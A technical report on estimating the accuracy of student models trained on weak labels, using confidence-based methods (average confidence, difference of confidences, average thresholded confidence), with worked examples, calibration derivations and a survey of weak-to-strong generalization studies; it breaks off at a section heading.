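# Confidence-based accuracy estimates for students trained on weak labels

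## Weak supervision, student accuracy and calibration

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a set of categories. Researchers normally measure its accuracy by comparing its answers with correct labels on a test set. When they have no correct labels, they can instead estimate accuracy from the probabilities that most classifiers attach to their answers. If a model's chosen answers have an average probability of 90%, perhaps about 90% of them are right. All such estimates depend on a relationship between how high a model's probabilities are and how often its answers are correct.

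The link between a model's confidence and its accuracy is in doubt when some of its training labels were wrong. In weak-to-strong training this happens by design, because a strong model (the student) learns from labels that a weaker model (the supervisor) produced. The student may end up more accurate than the supervisor, or it may reproduce the supervisor's mistakes. The research is motivated by situations where nobody has the correct labels needed to tell which has happened.

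### The weak-to-strong experiment

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) proposed the experiment as a stand-in for a problem that nobody could study directly. Developers steer language models largely through human ratings of their outputs, which works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad. Raters would often be unable to do this for a model far more capable than themselves. The experiment therefore uses a small model in place of the human rater and a large model in place of the superhuman model.

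The researchers, then at OpenAI, used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude in training compute. For each language task, they split the dataset in half, keeping questions with a shared premise together. They finetuned a small model, the supervisor, on the first half with correct labels. They then finetuned a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's predictions for the second half, which served as weak labels. They also finetuned the larger model on correct labels to get a "strong ceiling", a rough measure of what it can do on the task.

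They scored students by performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

Suppose the supervisor gets 70% right, the ceiling model 85% and the student 79%. The student has recovered 9 of the 15 points between supervisor and ceiling, so its PGR is 60%. A student no better than its supervisor scores 0%, and one that matches the ceiling scores 100%. Ten points of PGR equal 1.5 points of accuracy here, and less on a task with a narrower gap.

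On 22 language classification tasks converted to two-way choices, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. Results on chess puzzles were mixed, with a PGR near zero for the smallest supervisors. On reward modelling, where the model predicts which chatbot reply people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

A weak label can be hard, meaning a single class, or soft, meaning the supervisor's full set of class probabilities. Only a soft label distinguishes a 55–45 prediction from a 99–1 prediction. Burns and colleagues used soft labels for the language tasks; for chess, they used the single move the supervisor rated most likely. The choice of label affects the student's probabilities as well as its accuracy. Under the standard cross-entropy loss, a student that fits soft labels perfectly reproduces the supervisor's probabilities, while one that fits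 hard labels perfectly puts all its probability on the class the supervisor chose.

### Confidence and calibration

A model's confidence in a prediction is the probability it gives to the class it predicts. With two classes, confidence is never below 0.5. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate. For example, 80% of the predictions a calibrated model makes with confidence 0.8 are correct.

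Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of how far a model is from perfect calibration. To compute it, one groups predictions into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between mean confidence and the share correct in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. Here is an invented example with 200 predictions.

| Confidence range | Predictions | Mean confidence | Share correct | Difference |
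|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 50 | 0.60 | 0.64 | −0.04 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 50 | 0.80 | 0.72 | +0.08 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 100 | 0.96 | 0.86 | +0.10 |

The ECE is 0.25 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.08. Over the whole set, mean confidence is 0.83 and accuracy is 0.77, a difference of 0.06. This difference is smaller than the ECE because the model is slightly underconfident in the lowest bin, which offsets part of its overconfidence in the other bins.

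The difference can never exceed the ECE, and the derivation is short. Write w for the share of predictions in a bin and d for that bin's mean confidence minus its share correct. Mean confidence minus accuracy, over all predictions, is the sum of w × d across the bins. ECE is the sum of w × |d|. Adding numbers with mixed signs never gives a total larger in size than adding their absolute values, so

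|mean confidence − accuracy| ≤ ECE.

The converse does not hold, because mean confidence can equal accuracy even when the ECE is large. Suppose a model makes half its predictions with confidence 0.6 and gets all of them right, and makes the other half with confidence 1.0 and gets 60% of them right. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.8, yet the ECE is 0.4. Mean confidence gives the right accuracy here by luck, since the errors cancel on this dataset but may not cancel on another. A small ECE would rule that out, but computing ECE requires correct labels, which are scarce.

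*Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses marginal calibration error, which measures calibration for every class and not only the predicted one. For two classes, it is exactly twice the ECE.

Accuracy, calibration and ranking (whether correct answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones) are separate properties, as three hypothetical classifiers on a balanced two-way task show. The first guesses at random and always reports 0.5, so it is perfectly calibrated but no more accurate than chance. The second is right 95% of the time but reports 0.6 on every input, so it is accurate but badly calibrated, and its confidence can't be used to find its errors. The third is right only 55% of the time, with confidence 0.99 on its correct answers and 0.98 on its wrong ones. It ranks them perfectly, but its mean confidence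 exceeds its accuracy by more than 40 percentage points.

Rescaling a student's confidences can change their mean a lot and ruin calibration, but it doesn't affect accuracy or ranking if the order of the confidences and the predicted classes stay the same. A training method that rewards high confidence, such as the auxiliary confidence loss that Burns and colleagues tested, could in principle raise mean confidence without correcting any answers.

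### What correct labels are worth: early stopping

A developer can stop finetuning after any step. On the reward-modelling task, Burns and colleagues tracked the student's accuracy against correct labels during finetuning. When the student was only a little larger than its supervisor, accuracy typically rose throughout. When the gap was large, accuracy often rose and then started to drop well before the student had seen every training example once. They took the drop as a sign that the student was learning the supervisor's systematic errors. It came too early for memorisation of individual examples to be a good explanation.

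On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that stopping at the step with the best accuracy on correct labels gained about 15 points of PGR over the model at the end of training. It gained about 10 points over the best available method that doesn't use correct labels, which is to stop when accuracy on held-out weak labels peaks. Stopping on weak labels therefore gained only about 5 points over the end of training. For reward modelling, the gain from correct labels was about 5 points. They call stopping on correct labels "cheating" and do not offer it as a method. They also caution that the best accuracy in a noisy series of evaluations slightly overstates the true best.

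A student's accuracy on weak labels is a poor estimate of its true accuracy because it only measures agreement with the supervisor. A student that copied the supervisor on every input would score 100%, but its true accuracy would equal the supervisor's.

An accuracy estimate that needed no correct labels could be used to choose a checkpoint instead. But with the 15-point gap of the earlier example, the 10 points of PGR at stake amount to 1.5 points of accuracy, so the estimate would have to distinguish checkpoints that differ by that little. A constant bias would cancel when comparing checkpoints from the same run, but a bias that changed during training would distort the comparison. When deciding whether a student is good enough to use at all, even a constant bias would matter, because there is no comparison to cancel it. Burns and colleagues left open whether anyone can reliably estimate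 generalisation error without labels.

### Later work on overfitting to weak labels

These figures come from 2023 and the models of that time. Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly agree that students can overfit to weak labels, but they agree less on when this happens and how bad it gets.

Yao and colleagues ran the most useful follow-up for this report, because they tracked calibration along with accuracy. They trained students from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, both small by current standards, to pick the more harmless of two replies, using soft labels from the smallest model in each family. As they increased the number of passes over the data, the students became less accurate but better calibrated. Accuracy fell towards the supervisors' level, with GPT-2-XL ending up below its supervisor's 90.95%, and ECE fell towards the supervisors' values of 0.042 and 0.049. If this pattern is general,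 confidence is a safer guide to accuracy in an overfitted student than in a more accurate one that stopped training earlier, and the bias of a confidence-based estimate may well change during training. The point about bias is an inference, because ECE limits the size of the bias but does not determine its exact value.

Yao and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the student's calibration error can differ from the supervisor's when the two models' probabilities are close, but the limit is loose. For two classes, even a small average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.01 between their outputs allows their ECEs to differ by about 0.10.

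Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, studied mathematics problems for which the supervisor writes out a solution. They attribute the poor results of plain weak-to-strong training to wrong labels, so they first filter the questions. The supervisor answers each question ten times, and only questions on which enough answers agree go into the training set. The resulting student then answers the discarded questions, and its more consistent answers are added to the training set. With Llama 3 8B Instruct supervising Llama 3 70B on the GSM8K benchmark of school problems, accuracy rose from 75.20% to 81.50% and PGR from 7.19% to 120.50%, which means the student beat the model trained on correct solutions. The change in PGR is so large because the accuracy gap between supervisor and ceiling works out to under 6 points.

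Cleaner labels would help almost any student, so the gain does not prove that overfitting was the cause. On the harder MATH benchmark, stricter filtering thresholds also lowered the average difficulty of the remaining questions from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and past a certain point performance got worse. *Trust Functions* (2026) extends the filtering idea by training a predictor on the supervisor's internal states to predict which weak labels are correct, then training the student only on the labels with high scores.

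In a theoretical study, *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) trained small image-style networks on hard weak labels and found that early stopping mattered more when there was more weakly labelled data. Their supervisor was right 85.1% of the time. With 75 weakly labelled examples, the student fitted every label and ended near the supervisor's accuracy. With 2,000, it surpassed the supervisor without early stopping. With 20,000, it came close to perfect accuracy early on, while it still disagreed with the supervisor's wrong labels, then lost accuracy as further training made it fit them. A check on altered images of handwritten digits showed a similar rise and fall in the student's advantage, although the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

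Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, showed that early stopping lets the student outperform its supervisor in a simpler class of networks, and that the student's error can approach zero only if the supervisor's does. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) gives a more pessimistic result. In its framework, brief training on weak labels does not yield a consistent estimator, meaning one that converges on the true function as data accumulates. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derive that a well-pretrained student improves at first and then plateaus at a level set by the supervisor's bias, whereas others find a decline.

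Oliveira and Paquette (2026) give the most explicit account of when to stop training, in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*. They study regression, where the output is a number, and split the student's error into a part that shrinks as the student learns the target and a part that grows as it learns the supervisor's mistakes. If training never stops, the student's error equals the supervisor's. If training stops at the right time and the target is simple enough, the student's error is of the order of the square of the supervisor's, so a supervisor error of 0.1 gives a student error of roughly 0.01. The proof for the networks themselves depends on an approximation that they support with simulations but have not proved. Their formula for when to stop includes the supervisor's true error and the complexity of the target function, and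 a developer without correct labels would have to estimate both.

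## Three estimates of accuracy from a model's confidence

Average confidence, difference of confidences and average thresholded confidence all estimate a model's accuracy from its confidences. Researchers developed them for classifiers that are moved from data where their accuracy is known to data where it isn't, such as an X-ray classifier used at a new hospital, rather than for weak-to-strong training. The data with correct labels is called the source set, and the data without them is called the target set.

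### Definitions

Average confidence (AC) is the simplest of the three and needs no source set. It takes the mean confidence on the target set as the estimated accuracy:

AC = mean target confidence

Neural networks are often overconfident, which makes AC too high. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, therefore proposed difference of confidences (DoC). It starts from the accuracy on the source set and subtracts the fall in mean confidence from source to target:

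DoC = source accuracy − (mean source confidence − mean target confidence)

DoC can also be written as AC − (mean source confidence − source accuracy), which is AC minus the overconfidence that the developer measured on the source set.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) comes from Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. It counts examples and does not average their confidences:

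1. Measure the model's accuracy on the source set.
2. Find a threshold t such that the share of source examples with confidence above t equals that accuracy.
3. Report the share of target examples with confidence above t.

Garg and colleagues write all three as estimates of the error rate. For ATC, the estimate is the fraction of examples below the threshold. But their printed formulas for AC and DoC use mean confidence as if it were an error rate, and make sense only if "error" is replaced with "accuracy".

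ATC can rank examples by the confidence itself, called maximum confidence, or by negative entropy, which is the sum of p × log p over all the classes. Negative entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and lowest when the classes share it equally. With three classes, the predictions (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same maximum confidence, but their negative entropies are −0.67 and −0.95, so the second counts as less certain by this score.

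With two classes, the probability of one determines the probability of the other, so both scores rank the examples identically and give the same ATC estimate. This applies to the language tasks of Burns and colleagues, which all have two classes.

### A worked example with ten predictions

Suppose a two-class model makes ten predictions on each set and gets eight of the ten source predictions right. The numbers are invented.

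| Set | Confidences | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Source | .99 .97 .95 .92 .90 .85 .80 .70 .62 .55 | 0.825 |
| Target | .98 .94 .90 .84 .78 .72 .64 .60 .56 .52 | 0.748 |

AC is the mean target confidence, 74.8%. For DoC, mean confidence fell by 0.825 − 0.748 = 0.077, so the estimate is 80% − 7.7% = 72.3%. For ATC, eight of the ten source confidences must exceed the threshold, so it lies between 0.62 and 0.70, and we use the midpoint, 0.66. Six target confidences are above 0.66, so ATC is 60%.

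None of the estimates depends on which eight source answers were correct. But ATC depends on where in the gap the threshold goes. A threshold of .63 would also fit the source set, and it would make the ATC estimate 70%, because seven target confidences are above it. With thousands of source examples, the gaps between neighbouring confidences are usually tiny, so the choice hardly matters.

The source set still has to be fairly large. Garg and colleagues prove that when the target data comes from the same distribution as the source data, ATC's error is at most 2√(log(80) / (2n)) with 95% probability, where n is the number of source examples. This is 9.4 percentage points for 1,000 examples and 3.0 points for 10,000. Typical errors would be smaller than this worst-case bound.

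### What each estimate assumes

The calibration gap is mean confidence minus accuracy. It is positive when a model is overconfident on average. The error of each estimate is the estimate minus the true target accuracy, and short derivations from the definitions give its value.

| Estimate | Error | What makes the estimate exact |
|---|---|---|
| AC | target gap | Mean confidence equals accuracy on the target set |
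| DoC | target gap − source gap | The gap is the same on both sets |
| ATC | share of target examples wrong and above t − share right and below t | These two shares are equal |

The first row follows from the definition of AC. A model calibrated on the target set has a gap of zero, so AC is exact. Calibration on the source set doesn't guarantee this, because a model can be calibrated on one dataset and overconfident on another.

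The second row follows because DoC subtracts the source gap from AC. DoC can be accurate even if the model is badly overconfident, as long as its average overconfidence is the same on both sets.

The third row comes from splitting the target examples by whether they are right and whether they are above the threshold. ATC counts every answer above the threshold, and true accuracy counts every right answer. Both include the right answers above the threshold, so subtracting true accuracy from ATC leaves the wrong answers above it minus the right answers below it. On the source set, the choice of threshold makes these two groups equal in size. In the worked example, if the two wrong source answers were those at .92 and .55, one wrong answer is above the threshold of .66 and one right answer, at .62, is below it.

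ATC therefore needs the two kinds of mistake to keep balancing when the data changes, but it doesn't need every answer above the threshold to be right. Garg and colleagues give the same condition and note that some threshold would make the estimate exact on the target set. Finding that threshold would take correct target labels.

The confidences alone cannot show which estimate is closest, because the model in the example could have got either six or seven target answers right with the same confidences. With six right, ATC would be exact, while AC would be 14.8 points too high and DoC 12.3 points too high. With seven right, AC would be 4.8 points too high, DoC 2.3 points too high and ATC 10 points too low.

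### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is a common way to reduce overconfidence after training. A classifier computes a raw score (a logit) for each class and converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number, the temperature, before the conversion. A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and a temperature below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1. The predicted class stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

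With two classes, a temperature of 2 replaces the odds of the predicted class with their square root. A confidence of 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, so 0.90 becomes 0.988.

Developers fit the temperature on the source set. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) choose the temperature that brings mean source confidence as close as possible to source accuracy. If the two match exactly, the source gap is zero, so AC and DoC are identical.

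In the worked example, a temperature of about 1.18 lowers mean confidence from 0.825 to 0.80 on the source data and from 0.748 to 0.725 on the target data. AC drops from 74.8% to 72.5%, and DoC rises from 72.3% to 72.5%. ATC stays at 60% because scaling keeps two-class confidences in the same order and the threshold moves with them.

With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change the order of examples by confidence. Two examples with the same top probability may have different probabilities for the remaining classes, so a new temperature can change their top probabilities by different amounts. This can make ATC's estimate more or less accurate.

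### The first experiments

Guillory and colleagues tested twelve image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The oldest was AlexNet, and most of the others were variants of ResNet, a later and deeper design. The target sets fell into three groups. The natural shifts were datasets that other researchers had collected differently, including new photographs of the same categories, video frames, sketches and artistic renditions. The synthetic shifts were ImageNet photographs with added blur, noise or similar damage. The third group was one adversarial dataset, ImageNet-A, made of unaltered photographs chosen because they were hard for ImageNet classifiers.

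On the natural shifts, assuming that accuracy was the same as on the source set gave an average error of 23 percentage points. AC reduced this to 9.2 points. The best method reduced it to 5.0 points, which is the 46% reduction relative to AC that the paper reports.

That method differs slightly from DoC as defined above, because Guillory and colleagues fitted a regression to predict the loss of accuracy from the fall in confidence, using synthetic shifts for which they had correct labels. The version without the regression, which matches the formula here, had an error of 7.2 ± 1.6 points. That is about 22% below AC's error of 9.2 ± 1.9, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Much of the 46% therefore came from labelled examples of other shifts, which a developer may not have.

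The regression version was less accurate than AC on two of the eight synthetic corruptions, both types of blur. It also did not improve on AC for a network trained on heavily altered images. Every method was much less accurate on ImageNet-A, where AC was off by 47.6 points, DoC without regression by about as much, and the regression version by 38.9.

Garg and colleagues compared all three estimates on a wider range of data. They trained each network on source data only, used separate labelled source data to set the threshold and the temperature, and then estimated accuracy on many target sets. They used target labels only to score the estimates. Their data included CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, and ImageNet, each with natural and synthetic shifts. They also used four datasets from WILDS, a benchmark of shifts that occur in practice. In the WILDS datasets:

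- FMoW has satellite images from later years and different regions.
- RxRx1 has microscope images of cells from different experimental batches.
- Amazon has product reviews by different reviewers.
- CivilComments has online comments about different demographic groups, which the model classifies as toxic or not.

The table gives mean absolute error, the average distance between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. Each pair lists the error before and then after temperature scaling.

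| Data and shift | AC | DoC | ATC, maximum confidence | ATC, negative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, natural | 9.88 → 6.89 | 7.25 → 6.07 | 3.21 → 3.02 | 2.99 → 2.85 |
| CIFAR-10, synthetic | 16.50 → 11.91 | 13.87 → 11.08 | 4.65 → 4.25 | 4.21 → 3.87 |
| ImageNet, natural | 18.13 → 6.02 | 8.13 → 5.76 | 3.88 → 2.17 | 2.06 → 0.80 |
| ImageNet, synthetic | 24.62 → 8.51 | 13.55 → 7.90 | 3.34 → 2.53 | 2.61 → 4.89 |
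| FMoW | 33.53 → 12.84 | 5.94 → 4.45 | 3.06 → 2.70 | 3.02 → 2.72 |
| RxRx1 | 7.90 → 4.84 | 5.98 → 5.98 | 4.66 → 4.56 | 4.41 → 4.47 |
| Amazon | 8.01 → 2.38 | 2.40 → 2.28 | 1.65 → 1.62 | 1.60 → 1.59 |
| CivilComments | 16.76 → 11.03 | 13.31 → 10.99 | 7.14 | 7.14 |

ATC has the smallest error in every row, though on RxRx1 it beats scaled AC by less than half a point. Scaling helps AC most, as expected, since AC is the only estimate with no other correction for overconfidence. After scaling, AC and DoC are within about a point of each other everywhere except on FMoW. Scaling can increase the error when there are many classes: on ImageNet's synthetic shifts, it nearly doubled the error of ATC with negative entropy, from 2.61 to 4.89 points.

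CivilComments is the closest match to the weak-to-strong language experiments because it is a text task with two classes. It has a single ATC figure because neither the choice of score nor scaling changes the result there. ATC's error on it is 7.14 points, its largest in the table. Errors were even larger on image sets with subpopulations that the training data lacked.

Most of ATC's errors in the table are larger than the 1.5 points in the earlier checkpoint example. But these errors are averages over datasets for a fixed model, so they don't show how well ATC would rank checkpoints from one training run.

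Humphrey, Kuberski and colleagues (2022), in *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources*, extended AC to other measures of performance. If an example's calibrated probability of being positive is 0.9 and the model labels it positive, the method adds 0.9 to the expected number of true positives and 0.1 to the expected number of false positives. Negative predictions add to the expected numbers of true and false negatives in the same way. When the model always predicts the more probable class, AC is the expected number of correct predictions divided by the number of examples.

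They used the counts to estimate the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positives that the model finds. Their classifiers identified quasars in a sky survey. The true F1 score was about 0.8 over most of the sky but fell to about 0.2 in regions crowded with stars, and the estimated score fell with it. The estimates explained between 74% and 92% of the variation in F1, depending on the classifier. The method assumes that the probabilities are calibrated and that the relationship between inputs and labels hasn't changed. The estimates were less accurate in preliminary tests on other datasets where that relationship had changed.

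### Why no estimate works for every shift

Garg and colleagues prove that such assumptions are unavoidable. Suppose a developer knows everything about the source data, including its labels, and everything about the target inputs except their labels. The developer can work out the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier if and only if the assumptions allow only one relationship between target inputs and target labels.

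One direction of the proof is immediate, because knowing how labels depend on inputs is enough to compute any classifier's accuracy. For the other direction, suppose two different relationships between inputs and labels both fit everything the developer knows. On the inputs where they disagree, a classifier can always choose a class that the first relationship makes less likely than the second does. This classifier has a higher error rate under the first relationship than under the second. The developer sees the same data in both cases, so any method must give the same accuracy estimate in both, and that estimate must be wrong in at least one.

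An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose every input is either A or B, and the source set has equal numbers of each. Every A belongs to class 1, while 60% of Bs belong to class 0 and 40% to class 1. A classifier that answers 1 for A and 0 for B is right 80% of the time in the source set. In the target set, only a quarter of the inputs are A.

One possible reason is covariate shift, in which B inputs become more common but each kind of input keeps the same mix of labels. The classifier is then right on all of the A inputs and 60% of the B inputs, so its accuracy is 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 70%.

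Another possibility is that class 0 has become more common while the inputs within each class look the same as before. This is called label shift. In the source set, five in seven class 1 examples were A. If a quarter of the target inputs are A, class 1 must make up 35% of the target set and class 0 65%. The classifier is right on all the A inputs, which are all class 1, and on all the class 0 inputs, which are all B, so its accuracy is 25% + 65% = 90%.

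The model gives the same answers with the same confidences under both explanations, so AC, DoC and ATC each give the same estimate whether the true accuracy is 70% or 90%. Garg and colleagues make the same point with a mixture of two bell curves, for which every classifier has a different error rate under covariate shift than under label shift. This means that estimates that are accurate under one kind of shift may be inaccurate under another, but it doesn't imply that they are usually wrong.

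### A case in which ATC is exact

Garg and colleagues also describe a simple two-class problem in which ATC estimates accuracy correctly, apart from sampling error, however far the target data shifts in one particular way. Each input has two features. The first always indicates the true class, more strongly for some inputs than for others. The second usually indicates the true class but sometimes indicates the wrong one. A linear classifier adds the two features with fixed weights and relies partly on the second. The shift changes how often the second feature indicates the wrong class.

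In this example with invented numbers, s is the classifier's weighted sum, signed so that positive values favour the true class. The answer is right when s is positive, and confidence rises with the absolute value of s. The values of s are spread evenly from 1.4 to 5.4 when the clue is right and from −1 to 3 when it misleads.

The classifier makes errors only when the clue misleads, and it is wrong on a quarter of those examples. If the clue misleads on 20% of the source set, source accuracy is 95%, so ATC must place 5% of source examples below its threshold. The threshold is the confidence at which the absolute value of s is 0.5, because a quarter of the examples with a misleading clue have s between −0.5 and 0.5, and no other examples do.

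If the clue misleads on 60% of the target set, the error rate and the share of examples below the threshold both triple to 15%. ATC correctly gives 85%. With the usual conversion from s to a probability, AC gives 82.5% and DoC gives 86.9%. Doubling both weights would change the confidences but not the order of the examples, so ATC would still give 85%.

ATC stays exact here because the shift changes only the proportions of the two groups and leaves the mix of confidences within each group the same. Garg and colleagues point out that it can fail if the first feature covers a narrower range in the target set, which removes the easiest examples. If s stops at 0.25 instead of 3 when the clue misleads, the classifier gets 80% of those examples wrong, but only 60% of them are below the threshold. With the clue misleading on 60% of the target set, true accuracy is 52%, but ATC estimates 64%.

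They say that narrowing the range leads ATC to overestimate accuracy. In this worked version, ATC stays exact when the narrowing is mild. For example, if s stops at 1, half of the misled examples are wrong and half are below the threshold. ATC overestimates accuracy only when s stops below 0.5 and the threshold lies above every correct answer in the misled group.

### Refinements and tests in 2026

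Li and colleagues use a separate correction for each predicted class. A model trained on unbalanced classes tends to be overconfident when it predicts the common ones and underconfident when it predicts the rare ones. A single temperature or threshold can match overall source accuracy while being wrong for every class, so the estimate becomes inaccurate if the mix of classes changes.

Class-specific versions of temperature scaling, DoC and ATC fit a separate temperature, offset or threshold, respectively, for each predicted class. The tests covered 197 shifts, using unbalanced versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a skin-lesion classifier applied to seven datasets it had not trained on. The table gives mean absolute error in percentage points.

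| Method | One correction for all classes | One correction per class |
|---|---|---|
| AC after temperature scaling | 7.33 | 7.06 |
| DoC | 10.40 | 9.76 |
| ATC | 4.38 | 3.50 |
| ATC after temperature scaling | 4.45 | 2.93 |

The improvement is small for AC and DoC and larger for ATC. When the target set contained only the two rarest CIFAR-10 classes, per-class corrections reduced the error only from 27.0 to 21.7 points. Li and colleagues also averaged the outputs of several estimation methods, which gave an error of 3.09 points, compared with 4.86 for the best existing method. They used different combinations for different tasks and measures, so a developer with a new task might not do as well.

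They advise users to make sure that the labels mean the same thing in the source and target sets. If confidence might relate to correctness differently on the target data, they recommend checking the estimate against a small labelled sample.

In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) apply a related idea to safety classifiers, which label chatbot exchanges as safe or unsafe. They treat the two verdicts separately because a wrong "safe" lets harmful content through, while a wrong "unsafe" blocks something harmless. For each verdict, they train a small linear model on the classifier's internal activations to estimate the probability that the verdict agrees with a written policy. An AI judge, GPT-5-Nano, decides what the policy requires, so the estimates are of agreement with the judge. The judge matched human labels on about 92% of examples in one dataset and 93% in the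 other.

If these probabilities are calibrated on current data, their mean for each verdict equals that verdict's agreement rate. This is AC applied to one predicted class at a time. Sandoval and Topcu stress that the equality holds only while the probabilities stay calibrated, and new kinds of input can break that calibration.

They also work out what happens when both verdicts share one calibration. Suppose that, among items with a given score, 80% of verdicts are "safe" and 20% are "unsafe", and that "safe" verdicts are right 90% of the time and "unsafe" verdicts 60%. The best shared accuracy estimate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%, which is 6 points too low for "safe" verdicts and 24 points too high for the rarer "unsafe" ones.

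In all 60 of their comparisons, splitting by verdict made the corrected verdicts agree with the judge more often. Nearly all the gain came from training separate linear models. Adding separate calibrations changed average agreement by less than 0.03 percentage points. The comparisons tested verdict correction, so they don't directly show how much a split would improve an accuracy estimate.

Confidence alone was a poor guide to some of the classifiers' mistakes. In one dataset, the linear models caught 70% of the unsafe content missed by Llama-Guard-3, one of the three classifiers tested. Models that used only its confidence score caught 22%. Llama-Guard-3 had confidently labeled many of the missed items "safe".

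Sandoval and Topcu also used ATC as an alarm for changes in incoming data. The alarm was meant to sound when the share of items below ATC's threshold rose above a reference level, but it sounded in all 90 runs on data that had not changed. The share was 6.1% in the reference data and 7.3% in the later data, and an alarm that adds up evidence over thousands of items will eventually react to even a steady difference this small. The result is weak evidence about ATC's value for a single estimate, because the 90 runs came from one underlying stream and ATC was not designed for this use.

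## Students calibrated to weak labels instead of the truth

Average confidence uses a model's mean confidence as an estimate of its accuracy. The two need not be equal for a student trained on weak labels, because training rewards the student for predicting the supervisor's labels. If the student fits hard weak labels as well as possible, its mean confidence equals its rate of agreement with the supervisor, which can be far above or below its accuracy.

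### Why average confidence measures agreement

The derivation starts from the cross-entropy loss. On an example with a hard weak label, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the student gives to that label. Suppose there is a group of inputs that the student can't tell apart, and the supervisor labels 80% of them as class 1. If the student gives class 1 the probability p on all of them, its average loss is

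−0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p).

If 80% of the weak labels are class 1 and the student gives class 1 a probability of p, the average cross-entropy loss is 0.526 at p = 0.7, 0.500 at p = 0.8 and 0.545 at p = 0.9. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the minimum is at exactly 0.8. For any other share of class 1 labels, the best p also equals that share.

The best-fitting student therefore predicts class 1 on these inputs with confidence 0.8, and 80% of its predictions match the weak labels. The same reasoning applies to every other group of inputs. Over the whole set, mean confidence equals the share of predictions that match the supervisor's labels, so

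AC = A,

where A is the agreement between student and supervisor. The derivation assumes that the student has reached the minimum of the loss and that the target inputs resemble the training inputs. Correct labels don't appear in it anywhere.

*Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (Olmin and Lindsten, 2021) gives the general version, for any number of classes and any strictly proper loss, such as cross-entropy. Only the true probabilities of the training labels minimise such a loss, so when those labels are noisy, the minimising probabilities are those of the noisy labels.

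They then consider noise that replaces the correct label with a random other class. The noise rate may vary between inputs, as long as the correct label remains the most likely one. They prove that the most probable class stays the same for every input, so a well-fitted model keeps its accuracy, but its probabilities are no longer calibrated to the correct labels. In a small demonstration on artificial data, a network trained with 20% of its labels flipped was 98.4% accurate on clean test data, compared with 99.2% for one trained on clean labels, but it was clearly less certain. They also show that a well-known family of losses designed to tolerate label noise preserves accuracy but does not guarantee calibration.

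### The gap between agreement and accuracy

The gap between the student's agreement with the supervisor and the student's accuracy depends on how many of the supervisor's mistakes the student copies. The supervisor has accuracy a, and the student has accuracy s. The copied-error rate r is the share of the supervisor's mistakes on which the student gives the same wrong answer, and c is the share of the supervisor's correct answers that the student also gives.

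With two classes, a student that disagrees with a wrong supervisor must be right. This gives

A = ac + (1 − a)r

s = ac + (1 − a)(1 − r)

and subtracting the first line from the second gives

s − A = (1 − a)(1 − 2r).

If AC equals the student's agreement with the supervisor, it overestimates the student's accuracy when the student copies more than half of the supervisor's mistakes and underestimates it when the student copies fewer. The error can't exceed 1 − a, the supervisor's error rate, but AC is accurate only when the student copies close to half of the mistakes. With a supervisor that is right 70% of the time, the student has to copy between 47.5% and 52.5% of them for AC to be within 1.5 points of its true accuracy.

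In the first example of weak-to-strong training, the student was right 79% of the time and its supervisor 70%. Several combinations of c and r produce those accuracies but give very different values of AC.

| Supervisor's correct answers shared (c) | Supervisor's mistakes copied (r) | AC | Error of AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 91% | +12 points |
| 95% | 58% | 84% | +5 points |
| 90% | 47% | 77% | −2 points |

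Adding the two equations gives s + A = 2ac + (1 − a). If c stays fixed, agreement, and therefore AC, falls by one point for every point that accuracy rises. Suppose two students of this supervisor both share 95% of its correct answers, but one copies 70% of its mistakes and the other copies 50%. Their accuracies are 75.5% and 81.5%, while their AC estimates are 87.5% and 81.5%. A developer who chose the student with the higher AC would choose the less accurate one. The same could happen with checkpoints from one training run if the student copies more mistakes as training goes on.

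With more than two classes, the student can also disagree with a wrong supervisor and still be wrong, so its accuracy may be lower than the two-class formula gives:

s − A ≤ (1 − a)(1 − 2r).

AC is still too high whenever the student copies more than half of the supervisor's mistakes, but it is no longer always too low when the student copies fewer. Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time, and the student copies 40% of its mistakes, corrects 30% and gives a different wrong answer on the other 30%. AC is then too high by 0.3 × (0.4 − 0.3) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points, even though r is below one half.

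### Two supervisors with the same accuracy

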